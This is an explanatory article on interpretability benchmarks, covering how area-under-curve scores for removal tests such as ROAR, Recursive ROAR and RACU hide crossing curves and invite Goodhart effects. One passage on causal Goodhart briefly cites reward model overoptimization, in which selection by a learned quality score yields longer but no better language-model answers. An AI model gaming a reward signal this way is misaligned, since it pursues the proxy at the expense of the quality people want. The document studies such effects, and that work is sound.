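# Single aggregate scores in interpretability benchmarks: what they hide and how they can be gamed

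## Removal curves, areas under them, and Goodhart's law

Interpretability researchers study how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. They have proposed dozens of methods, which they compare using benchmarks that score every method on a fixed set of models, inputs and measurements. Benchmark designers often measure a method at several settings, plot the results as a curve, and then reduce the curve to one number, usually the area under it, to rank the methods. A single number that combines several measurements is called an aggregate score, and it leaves out detail that may matter to someone choosing a method. Once people select or tune methods by the score, it can also stop tracking the quality it is meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

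### Feature attributions and the missing answer key

Much of this benchmarking concerns feature attributions. A model takes an input with many parts, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a film review, and returns a prediction. A feature attribution method scores how much each part mattered to that prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that turns an input x with d features into a number f(x), and the attribution as a list of d numbers that divides the credit for f(x) among the features. With images, people usually view the list as a heat map. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, moves in a straight line from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. LIME, another widely used method, makes many altered copies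 of the input and fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for those copies.

There is usually no answer key for checking such a list. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains the word "dull" or the word "clumsy", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a method that deletes one word at a time gives both words a score of zero. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, gives each word half the credit. Even though we know exactly how this classifier works, we can't determine which attribution is right, only which properties each has. The Shapley scores add up to the whole change in the prediction when both words are deleted, a property called completeness, and the two zeros do not. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the question of which method is correct ill-posed in most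 cases, because the answer depends on which properties one prefers. The disagreements are large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features.

Some benchmarks use human judgement in place of an answer key, scoring explanations by their overlap with the words or sentences that annotators marked as important. This overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. An explanation is both convincing to a user and faithful to system A. If system B, which has a different decision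 process, replaces A and the explanation stays the same, the explanation is just as convincing but no longer faithful.

### Removing the top-ranked parts

Testers usually get around this problem by testing a consequence of the attribution. If the top-ranked parts of the input matter to the model, it should do badly without them. The tester ranks the pixels of each test image by their attribution scores, blanks out the top quarter, and records the model's accuracy over the whole test set. The tester then repeats this with the top half, the top three quarters, and all of the pixels. The removal curve plots accuracy against the share of pixels removed, though some benchmarks plot the model's confidence in its original answer instead. A low curve counts in favour of the attribution method because it means accuracy fell early. For comparison, the tester also removes pixels at random, and a method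 whose curve is no lower than this random baseline has found nothing useful.

An image file cannot have a hole in it, so removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, such as black, the average colour, a blurred version of the surroundings, or a value from another image. Researchers call this replacement an ablation. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between attribution methods to this choice of what a feature's absence means. One can use reference values regardless of context, or values that are plausible given the remaining features. The two approaches agree only if the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring pixels are not. A photograph with a grey patch also differs from anything the model saw in training, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from the patch being unfamiliar. The ROAR benchmark retrains the model after each removal for this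 reason. A removal curve is therefore already a measurable proxy for faithfulness before anyone summarises it.

The same construction also works for things other than pixels. Researchers draw similar curves for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Benchmark designers also compress results into summary scores for sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many.

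### The area is an average

Suppose the tester measures the curve at removal shares x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ and finds the heights y₀, y₁, …, yₙ. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. Each strip has a width and a mean height, so

area = Σ (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) × (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2.

Every inner height appears in two strips, so yᵢ has the weight (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)/2, half the distance between its two neighbours. The weight of each end point is half the distance to its only neighbour. The weights add up to xₙ − x₀, which is 1 if the measurements run from 0 to 100%, so the area is then a weighted average of the curve's heights. Over a shorter range, one divides the area by the length of the range to get the average. The weights depend only on where the curve is measured. If a benchmark has ten measurements below 20% removal and one at 100%, the stretch between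 the last two points gets most of the weight, and if it stops at 50%, everything beyond that gets none.

Take two attribution methods measured at five evenly spaced points:

| Share of input removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the area | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Accuracy, method A (%) | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy, method B (%) | 90 | 70 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

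The area for A is 90/8 + (40 + 40 + 40)/4 + 10/8 = 42.5, and for B it is 90/8 + (70 + 40 + 10)/4 + 10/8 = 42.5, so the methods are equally good by this score. But they differ when the area is split at 50% removal. Lower is better, so A is better over the first half, with 26.25 against B's 33.75, and B is better over the second, with 8.75 against A's 16.25.

Method A suits someone who wants to glance at the brightest spot of a heat map and see what the model relied on, because it ranks the most important pixels first. But after the top three quarters of A's ranking have been removed, the remaining quarter still supports 40% accuracy, so A ranked some useful pixels near the bottom. With B, accuracy at that stage is down to 10%, the same as with no input at all. B is therefore better for someone who needs assurance that the low-ranked pixels contain no useful information.

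The tie depends on where the tester measured. Without the measurement at 75%, the straight line runs from 50 to 100%, and the areas become 38.75 for A and 46.25 for B. Without the one at 25%, they become 48.75 for A and 41.25 for B. Each method wins by 7.5 points on one of these grids, although the images, model and attributions are the same.

In general, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the heights of curves A and B at each measured point, and let wᵢ be any non-negative weights. The difference between the two scores is Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ). If A's curve lies below B's at every measured point, no term in the sum is positive, so no choice of weights can put B ahead. If the curves cross, A is lower at some point p and B is lower at some other point q. Putting all the weight on p puts A ahead, and putting it all on q puts B ahead. The order stays the same in each case if every other point gets a small enough positive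 weight. So whenever two curves cross, some weighting reverses the order given by the area. In the example, the difference reduces to 30 × (w₇₅ − w₂₅), so A comes out ahead exactly when the 25% point weighs more than the 75% point. Even spacing made the two weights equal, so the scores tied.

The rule covers only the measured points, and curves can cross unseen between them. It also determines only the order of the areas. Even when one curve lies below the other throughout, the size of the gap between their areas depends on the weights. Percentage comparisons of areas are particularly unreliable because all curves share their end points, where either no pixels or all pixels have been removed and their ranking makes no difference. In the example, those two points contribute 12.5 of each method's 42.5, and they would contribute the same amount for any other method.

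### Goodhart's law

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to get a good score. Economists encountered the problem of what happens when people do try before machine-learning researchers did. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer the quantity of money to control inflation. Money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to pick the measure with the steadiest past relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an account written in Goodhart's first person and posted on a central-banking blog without a named author, grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway. But it describes as remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

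In July 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper, identifies it as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In it he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart himself has described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

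Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens, and there is more than one reason. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relation between a goal and the proxy used for it, and they distinguish four variants. (They add that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.)

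*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. Let the proxy M equal the goal G plus random noise. Picking the option with the highest M favors both high G and high noise, so the winner's G will on average be lower than its M. If G and the noise are both normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, an option whose M is ten points above the mean has an expected G only 10 × var(G)/(var(G) + var(noise)) points above it, or five points if the variances are equal. If a researcher tries fifty attribution methods on two hundred images and keeps the one with the best area under the removal curve, part of its lead will probably disappear on new images. The central banks ran the same risk when they chose the measure of money that looked steadiest, regardless of how commercial banks responded.

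*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when strong selection reaches a region where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did before. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares the move from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the move from interpolation to extrapolation, and describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. For instance, the area might track faithfulness well among ordinary attribution methods, but an exhaustive search over pixel orderings could find one whose first removals form a pattern that confuses the model, regardless of what the model relied on in the intact image.

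*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by means other than advancing the goal. A teacher who alters marks, for example, raises the class's results without improving its learning. If faithful heat maps tend to be compact, and a benchmark therefore rewards compactness, a developer can raise the score by removing the faint parts of every map without making any map more faithful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a parallel in language model training. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a model that predicts quality may learn to score long answers higher. Selecting answers by its predictions then yields longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that this will look much like regressional Goodhart in experimental data, so results alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

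*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a lender might know that an auditor will test its credit model by blanking out inputs. To pass the audit, the lender could train the model to recognise them and respond in whatever way makes the submitted explanation look faithful. This worry has some basis, since Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce almost any attribution map while barely changing the model's predictions.

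The variants of Goodhart's law that can occur depend on how people use a score. Scott Garrabrant's original 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that someone who only chooses between finished algorithms by their test results need not worry about the causal variant, because the choice does not change how any algorithm performs. Regressional and extremal effects can still occur. The causal variant becomes possible once a developer changes or trains a method with the score in mind.

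The variants also differ in how much harm they do. Garrabrant advises that under regressional Goodhart alone, one should still take the option with the highest proxy value, because it remains the best choice even though it will fall short of that value. A reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this is just irreducible error, and that Goodhart's law should be about things going wrong unexpectedly. The objection is fair for well-behaved noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy equals the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if extreme discrepancies are common enough to follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest proxy values a higher proxy goes with a lower goal, and the top-ranked option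 is no longer the best choice. It is therefore important to know how often an explanation score is wildly wrong, which an average error rate does not show.

### Lost detail without Goodhart, and Goodhart without lost detail

Methods A and B tie because the differences between their curves in the two halves cancel when the area is added up. This would have happened the first time anyone computed the score. The tie is not a Goodhart effect, because that requires someone to have selected, tuned or trained using the score, and nobody selected or tuned A or B that way.

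Publishing the whole curve restores the detail lost in averaging but does much less against Goodhart effects. If a developer has tuned a method until its curve is low at every point, without making its heat maps more faithful, every weighting of the points will rank the wrong method first. Only a separate measurement of faithfulness could reveal this. Averaging can also make gaming easier. A developer of method B who noticed the tie could drop the measurement at 25% and report 41.25 against 48.75, choosing the grid for the score it gives.

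Schuff and colleagues looked for both problems on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, which ranks systems that answer questions from Wikipedia text and mark the sentences that support the answer. The ranking score, joint-F1, combines the correctness of the answer with that of the marked sentences. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. A factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, put the answer scores in one group with people's ratings of correctness, but put joint-F1 in a group with no human ratings. Two systems with similar joint-F1 could therefore differ in how useful or understandable people found them. The score omits this detail, though part of the problem may be that joint-F1 never measured those qualities.

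Their evidence for Goodhart's law is that the correlation between joint-F1 and the human ratings fell over time, from moderately positive to weak and in places negative. They measured it in twelve-month windows sliding across the submission dates. The decline fits the law, but the evidence is thin. There were only ten systems, so each window contains just a few, and each system had five raters. The ratings also concern perceived quality, because the study assumed the explanations were faithful. The researchers didn't observe anyone tuning for joint-F1. Later systems may instead have had similar scores near the top of the scale, where small differences would predict ratings poorly even if every team had ignored the leaderboard.

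## The ROAR benchmark and the request for one number

ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is a benchmark for attribution methods on image classifiers. It produces removal curves, but with a newly trained network at every point. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR and presented the curves without an area score. One of the paper's reviewers asked for the area as well.

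### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues start with a trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top 10% of each image's pixels with the average colour, train a new ResNet-50 from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. They then do the same with the top 30, 50, 70 and 90%. Training results vary between runs, so each point on the accuracy curve is the average of five runs.

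Retraining takes the most computation of any step in this procedure, and earlier removal tests skipped it. The reason for including it comes from a comparison that uses no attribution method. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.68%. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels and tested the original network, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the pictures was still there. Only 13 of the 76 points lost without retraining were due to missing information. The rest of the drop came from showing the network images unlike any in its training data. Without retraining, researchers would credit that drop to whichever attribution method had chosen the pixels.

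### Results against random removal

Besides ImageNet, the study used Food-101, which contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap, which contains photographs of bird species. The three base methods were the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output for a class is to each pixel; Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but discards negative signals as they pass back through the network; and Integrated Gradients, with a black image as its reference. Each also had three ensemble forms, which make 15 copies of the image with random noise added and compute an attribution for each. SmoothGrad averages the 15 attributions, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. Two controls did not use the model. One removed pixels at random, and the other used a Sobel filter to rank pixels by how likely they were to lie on an edge. The study also ran a reverse test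 that keeps the top pixels and removes the others. For the two tests together, the researchers built 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

The base methods mostly did worse than random removal. With 90% of the pixels removed, accuracy on ImageNet was 66.75% for the gradient, 68.20% for Integrated Gradients and 70.38% for Guided Backprop, against 63.53% for random removal. SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients worse. It improved Guided Backprop to 64.93% on ImageNet, still worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. VarGrad applied to the gradient lowered accuracy to 10.41%. These two methods give similar results because a variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, and for many images the mean is small. Hooker and colleagues did not explain why they work so well, but noticed that both tend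 to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the image.

The amount of pixel removal needed to separate the methods from random removal depends on the dataset. On Food-101, the six squared ensembles are only one to three points below random removal with 10% of the pixels removed, and 41 to 60 points below it at 90%. On ImageNet, the gap is two to three points at 10% and 34 to 53 at 90%. On Birdsnap, it is already 17 to 21 points at 10%. A bird may take up a small part of the photograph, so a method that finds it can remove most of the useful pixels in the first step.

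Even a verbal summary can leave out part of a curve. Hooker and colleagues write that the base methods did worse than random at every removal level on every dataset. But in their accuracy table, Guided Backprop at 10% removal is slightly better than random on all three datasets, by 0.4 points on ImageNet, 0.6 on Food-101 and 1.6 on Birdsnap.

### "A tradeoff made by any aggregate statistic"

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) accepted *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and published three reviews of it. Reviewer 1 thought it would be nice to summarise ROAR in one number, such as the area under the accuracy curves, and expected the benchmark to have much more impact that way. The reviewer granted that this would obscure richer insights but called it "a tradeoff made by any aggregate statistic". Hooker and colleagues said in their reply, which NeurIPS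 also published, that they would consider using the area when benchmarking further methods, but that "sometimes the curve itself provides additional information".

They gave no example in that answer, but the paper's accuracy results include several. The table below shows five of the Birdsnap curves, which all start at 66.65% accuracy on unaltered images. The last column is the trapezoidal area from 0 to 90% removal, rescaled to an average accuracy, so lower is better.

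| Ranking of pixels (Birdsnap) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarGrad with Guided Backprop | 38.63 | 24.12 | 16.29 | 10.16 | 5.20 | 22.0 |
| Random | 60.11 | 55.65 | 51.10 | 46.45 | 38.12 | 52.0 |
| SmoothGrad with Guided Backprop | 54.67 | 53.37 | 51.13 | 50.07 | 47.71 | 52.5 |
| Guided Backprop | 58.47 | 57.64 | 55.47 | 57.28 | 59.76 | 58.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64.79 | 64.91 | 64.12 | 63.64 | 60.30 | 64.0 |

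The areas preserve the paper's main finding. VarGrad is 30 points better than random removal, and Integrated Gradients is 12 points worse. VarGrad's curve is below the other four at every measured level, so it would rank first under any weighting of the levels.

SmoothGrad with Guided Backprop beats random removal by 5.4 points at 10% and loses to it by 9.6 points at 90%, and the two curves cross almost exactly in the middle. These differences nearly cancel in the last column, where the two areas are half a point apart, so the method looks as if it had learned nothing about the image. The pixels it ranks highest do matter more than average, but so do many of those it ranks lowest. Chance differences between training runs can't explain the gaps at 10% and 90%, since the highest variance that Hooker and colleagues reported for Birdsnap in their reply was 0.12%. The order by area also depends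 on where the measurements stop. If the benchmark had ended at 70% removal, SmoothGrad with Guided Backprop would have beaten random removal by 53.5 to 54.8.

On the other two datasets, the same method is also ahead of random removal at 10 and 30% and behind it at 70 and 90%. The areas are again nearly equal, at 69.9 for the method and 69.5 for random removal on ImageNet, and 75.7 and 76.2 on Food-101, so they hide the crossing on all three datasets.

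Someone choosing between good methods would face the problem too. On Food-101, VarGrad has an area of 63.1 with the gradient and 63.2 with Guided Backprop. The Guided Backprop version is better at 10% removal, with an accuracy of 77.76% against 79.55%, but the gradient version is clearly better at 90%, with 15.69% against 23.88%.

Guided Backprop's average score of 58.0 also hides a rise in accuracy that is visible in the full curve. Accuracy falls to 55.47% at 50% removal and then rises to 59.76% at 90%, although the networks at 90% have much less of each image to learn from. This suggests that something besides the loss of information affects the results. One possibility is that the choice of pixels gives the networks clues, since the blanked pixels differ from image to image and their outline can contain information about the object.

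Hooker and colleagues measured at several levels partly because features can be redundant. If several features contain the same information, the retrained network can use whichever remain, so accuracy may not drop until the last of them is removed. They expected this redundancy to produce a sudden drop late in the curve. A later variant, Recursive ROAR, addresses it by recomputing the attributions after each retraining.

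### Information in the data or decisions of the model

Reviewer 2 called the idea of retraining simple, original and clever, but asked what ROAR measures. ROAR discards the model that the attribution is supposed to explain and trains new ones, so in this reviewer's view it does not test whether the attribution is faithful to the original model. The reviewer gave the example of a classifier that recognises handwritten digits only by decoy pixels planted in the corner of the image. A faithful attribution highlights the corner. But once the corner is blank, a retrained network learns to read the digit itself and accuracy stays high, so ROAR would give a correct explanation a bad result.

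The paper acknowledges that the evaluated model differs from the explained one, but argues that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels were either uninformative or redundant. The corner pixels are redundant, so the test misses the original model's reliance on them.

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with a known answer, and this check also bears on the reviewer's question. Each example has 16 features,

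x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label is whether z is positive. The numbers z, η and ε are random, and a and d are fixed lists of 16 weights. Only the first four weights in a are nonzero, so only four features contain any trace of z. The researchers fitted a least-squares model and tried the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 other features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone, at 75% removal, and only then fell. They concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed a bad ranking.

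The formula also allows another reading, in which the original model relied on the 12 features without signal. All 16 features share the noise η, which is about ten times as large as the signal, so a least-squares model will in general use those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. This is why the original model failed without them. A retrained model can cancel the noise using the four remaining features alone. On this reading, the test without retraining correctly identified what the fitted model used, while ROAR correctly identified where the data contain information on the label. An attribution method can do well on one test and badly on the other, whether the results are reported as a curve or an area.

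This distinction also weakens the finding that popular methods are worse than random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced that result on three small image datasets and traced much of it to negative scores. Suppose a photograph shows a cat whose striped fur is stronger evidence for "tiger" than for "cat", so the stripes get negative scores for "cat". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the stripes are among the last to go, and a new network can learn to recognise cats by them. In one example with Integrated Gradients, Cai and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score instead, and accuracy with 90% of pixels removed fell to 6% below the accuracy with random removal.

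The accuracies in the ROAR paper fit this explanation. With Integrated Gradients under SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, a network trained only on the top-ranked tenth of the pixels reaches 65.36%, and one trained only on the bottom-ranked tenth reaches 64.54%. A random tenth gives about 38%. Both ends of the ranking therefore contain nearly everything a network needs, as expected if the bottom consists of pixels with large negative scores, though the shape of the blanked area could also provide clues. In Hooker and colleagues' tests, squaring alone, which removes the sign, also moved the base methods slightly ahead of random removal. The base methods' poor results are thus partly due to how ROAR uses signed scores.

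Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top pixels instead and retraining only the last layer of the original network, which stays closer to the model being explained. They defend this partly on the grounds that Integrated Gradients then comes first, as theory would predict. That argument is somewhat circular, because a benchmark is meant to test such predictions. When Integrated Gradients did no better than random on SwinT, a newer type of network, they looked for the fault in the method rather than in their benchmark. Their diagnosis of negative scores is better supported, because it doesn't depend on which method ought to win.

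### Coarse maps and blurred attributions

Reviewer 3 suspected that ROAR favours attributions with a few large patches over those with fine detail. Reviewer 1 had asked for a test of Grad-CAM, whose heat maps are coarse because it works on a network's internal, lower-resolution layers, but the final version of the paper has no Grad-CAM results. In its acceptance note, NeurIPS told Hooker and colleagues that their paper had been "discussed extensively and controversially" and asked for significant changes to the exposition.

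Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested the suspicion directly. They began with two ways of removing pixels that ignore the model. One blanks pixels scattered at random over the image, as Hooker and colleagues did. The other blanks a single rectangle of the same total area at a random position. On CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs, retrained networks had these accuracies:

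| Share of image removed (CUB-200) | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scattered pixels (%) | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One random rectangle (%) | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither ranking contains any information about a model, but the rectangle scores better at every level, by 10 points at the start and 57 at the end. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered removal leaves the new network a sample of every region, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. The average heights of the curves from 10 to 90% are 70.0 for scattered removal and 31.2 for the rectangle. Publishing the full curves would not help here, because the rectangle's curve is lower, and therefore better, throughout and would rank first under any weighting.

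This affects how to interpret the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which also blank out whole objects. Hooker and colleagues compared them with removing scattered random pixels, but a random baseline of equally coarse patches would have been harder to beat. On CUB-200, removing a randomly placed rectangle covering 90% of the image can reduce accuracy to about 5%, so VarGrad's low accuracy on Birdsnap at high removal levels is weak evidence of faithfulness. Its result at low removal levels is more convincing. Removing a tenth of the pixels lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by 28 points, while on CUB-200 a random rectangle of that size lowered accuracy by only 10 points more than scattered pixels did. This comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ. On ImageNet and Food-101, however, the squared ensembles gain most of their lead at high removal levels, where coarseness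 alone could plausibly account for more of it.

Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary attributions with two standard image filters before running ROAR. The Gaussian filter averages each score with those nearby, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest in a three-by-three neighbourhood. Neither filter has access to the model or the image, so the blurred map cannot contain more information about the model than the original did. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The researchers tested nine kinds of map on three datasets at removal levels of 10, 30 and 50%, which makes 81 comparisons per filter. Max-pooling lowered accuracy, and so improved the ROAR result, in 74 of them, and the Gaussian filter did so in 76. In ROAD, a variant of ROAR meant to reduce clues from the shape of the blanked area, the counts were 76 for max-pooling and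 78 for the Gaussian filter.

These counts cover only the direction of the change, and some of the differences were small. The effect was largest on CUB-200. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, which fits the explanation because its maps are already coarse.

They also constructed a case in which the blurred map is certainly worse as an explanation. An image consists of two random bits, and the label is the first bit. The original map ranks the first bit higher for one model and the second bit higher for another, and each model is equally likely. Removing the top-ranked bit therefore destroys the label half of the time. The blurred map replaces both scores with their sum, minus a tiny amount for the second bit, so it always ranks the first bit higher. Because the sum is the same for both models, the map contains no information about which model it is supposed to explain. Yet removing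 the top-ranked bit now always destroys the label, which is the best possible ROAR result.

The inference is less secure with real images. The theorem rules out added information, but a map can become more accurate without it. The average of ten readings from an unreliable thermometer contains no more information than the readings themselves, yet it is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading. Blurring might similarly correct a noisy ranking of pixels, in which case part of the improvement in ROAR would reflect a more accurate map. Song and colleagues claim only that a better ROAR result is not by itself evidence of a more informative attribution, and their experiments support that claim. The random rectangles support it more strongly, because in that case there is no knowledge of a model that the rectangle could bring out.

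A developer could improve a ROAR result by adding a blur in one line of code. If the blur raised the score without making the attribution more faithful, this would be what Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. Song and colleagues showed that this is possible, but not that anyone has done it. The area score would not be the cause, because the blur improves individual points on the curve.

To make the bias visible, they recommend reporting how coarse each method's masks are alongside its ROAR results. They measure coarseness by total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels tend to be removed or kept together. Across the unblurred methods, a linear fit on total variation explained 82 to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level. This correlation is based on a small number of methods, and it could arise because ROAR favours coarse masks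 or because the coarser methods were also more faithful. Giving every method masks of the same coarseness, as Reviewer 3 had suggested in 2019, could separate these explanations.

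## Relative area between curves in Recursive ROAR

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text classifiers, with words in place of pixels, and changes how it handles redundant words. It also adds the single score that the 2019 reviewer had wanted, called the relative area between curves (RACU). The paper includes the curves too, so readers can check what the score leaves out.

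### Redundant words

Their example is the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose a model relies on "great" and a faithful attribution ranks that word first. Plain ROAR masks "great" and retrains the model, but the retrained model can still predict the sentiment from "liked", so the attribution looks useless.

In Recursive ROAR, the tester masks the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest attributions in each text, trains a new model on the masked texts, and computes new attributions from that model. If the attribution method is faithful, "liked" now ranks near the top, and the next step masks it. The tester repeats these steps, keeping earlier tokens masked, until every token is masked.

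Madsen and colleagues checked this on the artificial data with 16 features from the original ROAR paper, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution. The recursive curve matched the curve for the best possible removal order, while plain ROAR gave a worse one. On real data, a set of long, repetitive medical records used to detect diabetes, the gradient method beat random masking only in the recursive version.

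However, recursion strengthens the objection that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution is supposed to explain. Only the first 10% of the masked tokens come from the original model's attributions, and each later batch comes from those of a newly trained model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the results describe a type of model on a task, not any particular trained model.

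### Computing the score

Let rᵢ be the share of tokens masked at step i, pᵢ the performance when the attribution chooses the tokens, and bᵢ the performance when they are chosen at random. At the last step, n, everything is masked and performance is bₙ. Then RACU = N/D, where

N = Σ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) × [(bᵢ − pᵢ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)] / 2,

D = Σ (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) × [(bᵢ − bₙ) + (bᵢ₊₁ − bₙ)] / 2.

N is the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve, counted as negative wherever the attribution does worse than random masking. D is the same area for an ideal attribution, which immediately lowers performance to its level when everything is masked. A score of 0% therefore means the attribution is no better than random on average, and 100% means it matches the ideal.

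The table shows made-up accuracies for a classifier with two equally common classes:

| Share of tokens masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | RACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 90 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 50 | 0% |
| Method A | 90 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 50% |
| Method B | 90 | 50 | 55 | 70 | 50 | 50% |
| Method C | 90 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 0% |

Method A is 20, 15 and 10 points below random masking at the three inner steps, so N = 0.25 × (20 + 15 + 10) = 11.25. The random curve is 40, 30, 25 and 15 points above its final level at the first four steps. The first of these counts half, so D = 0.25 × (20 + 30 + 25 + 15) = 22.5. The score is N / D = 50%.

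Method B has the same score as A but a very different curve. Masking the top quarter of B's ranking reduces accuracy to chance, while A's accuracy stays above chance until everything is masked. But at 75% masking, B is 5 points worse than random, which cancels part of its early lead. Method C is 5 points better than random at the first inner step and 5 points worse at the last, so it scores zero. Madsen and colleagues interpret a score of zero or less as "distinctly not faithful", even though C's top-ranked words matter more than random ones.

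Subtracting the random curve stops the shared end points from diluting the differences between methods, because those points contribute nothing to N. But for a given model and dataset, the random curve and D are the same for every method, so RACU ranks the methods in the same order as the plain area. If two curves cross, the order still depends on the weighting.

Dividing by D matters for comparing datasets or models, but it is risky when D is small. Suppose 86% of the texts belong to one class, and accuracy under random masking falls only from 90% to 89, 88, 87 and finally 86%. D is then 2. A method that is one point better than random at each inner step scores 37.5%, while the same lead in the first example would score 3.3%. A one-point fluctuation between training runs would change the score just as much. Madsen and colleagues warn that the score becomes chaotic on heavily biased datasets,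 and they expect a wide confidence interval to reveal the problem.

### Results on eight datasets

The researchers tested two kinds of model. BiLSTM-attention is an older design that reads a text in both directions and gives each word an attention weight. RoBERTa is a language model trained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned for each task. The four attribution methods were attention weights, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients. Attention was tested only on the BiLSTM, because RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights and no standard way to combine them. The eight datasets included film reviews, medical records, pairs of sentences and artificial stories. Each result is an average over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

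The table gives some of the RACU scores as percentages, with the intervals in brackets. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in bAbI-3 it answers a question by combining three sentences from an artificial story.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Integrated Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.1 (−0.2 to 5.5) | 32.5 (31.5 to 33.4) | 25.4 (23.4 to 28.5) | 35.1 (33.4 to 37.5) |
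| SNLI | 18.7 (15.2 to 23.8) | −13.9 (−18.9 to −8.9) | 50.7 (49.9 to 51.8) | 56.7 (55.6 to 57.7) |
| Diabetes records | 57.4 (50.4 to 65.2) | 11.4 (−3.6 to 19.8) | 57.9 (38.1 to 72.3) | 26.1 (1.0 to 38.1) |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 (65.4 to 82.1) | 25.9 (16.8 to 34.4) | 34.0 (18.9 to 48.6) | −27.9 (−77.0 to −9.9) |

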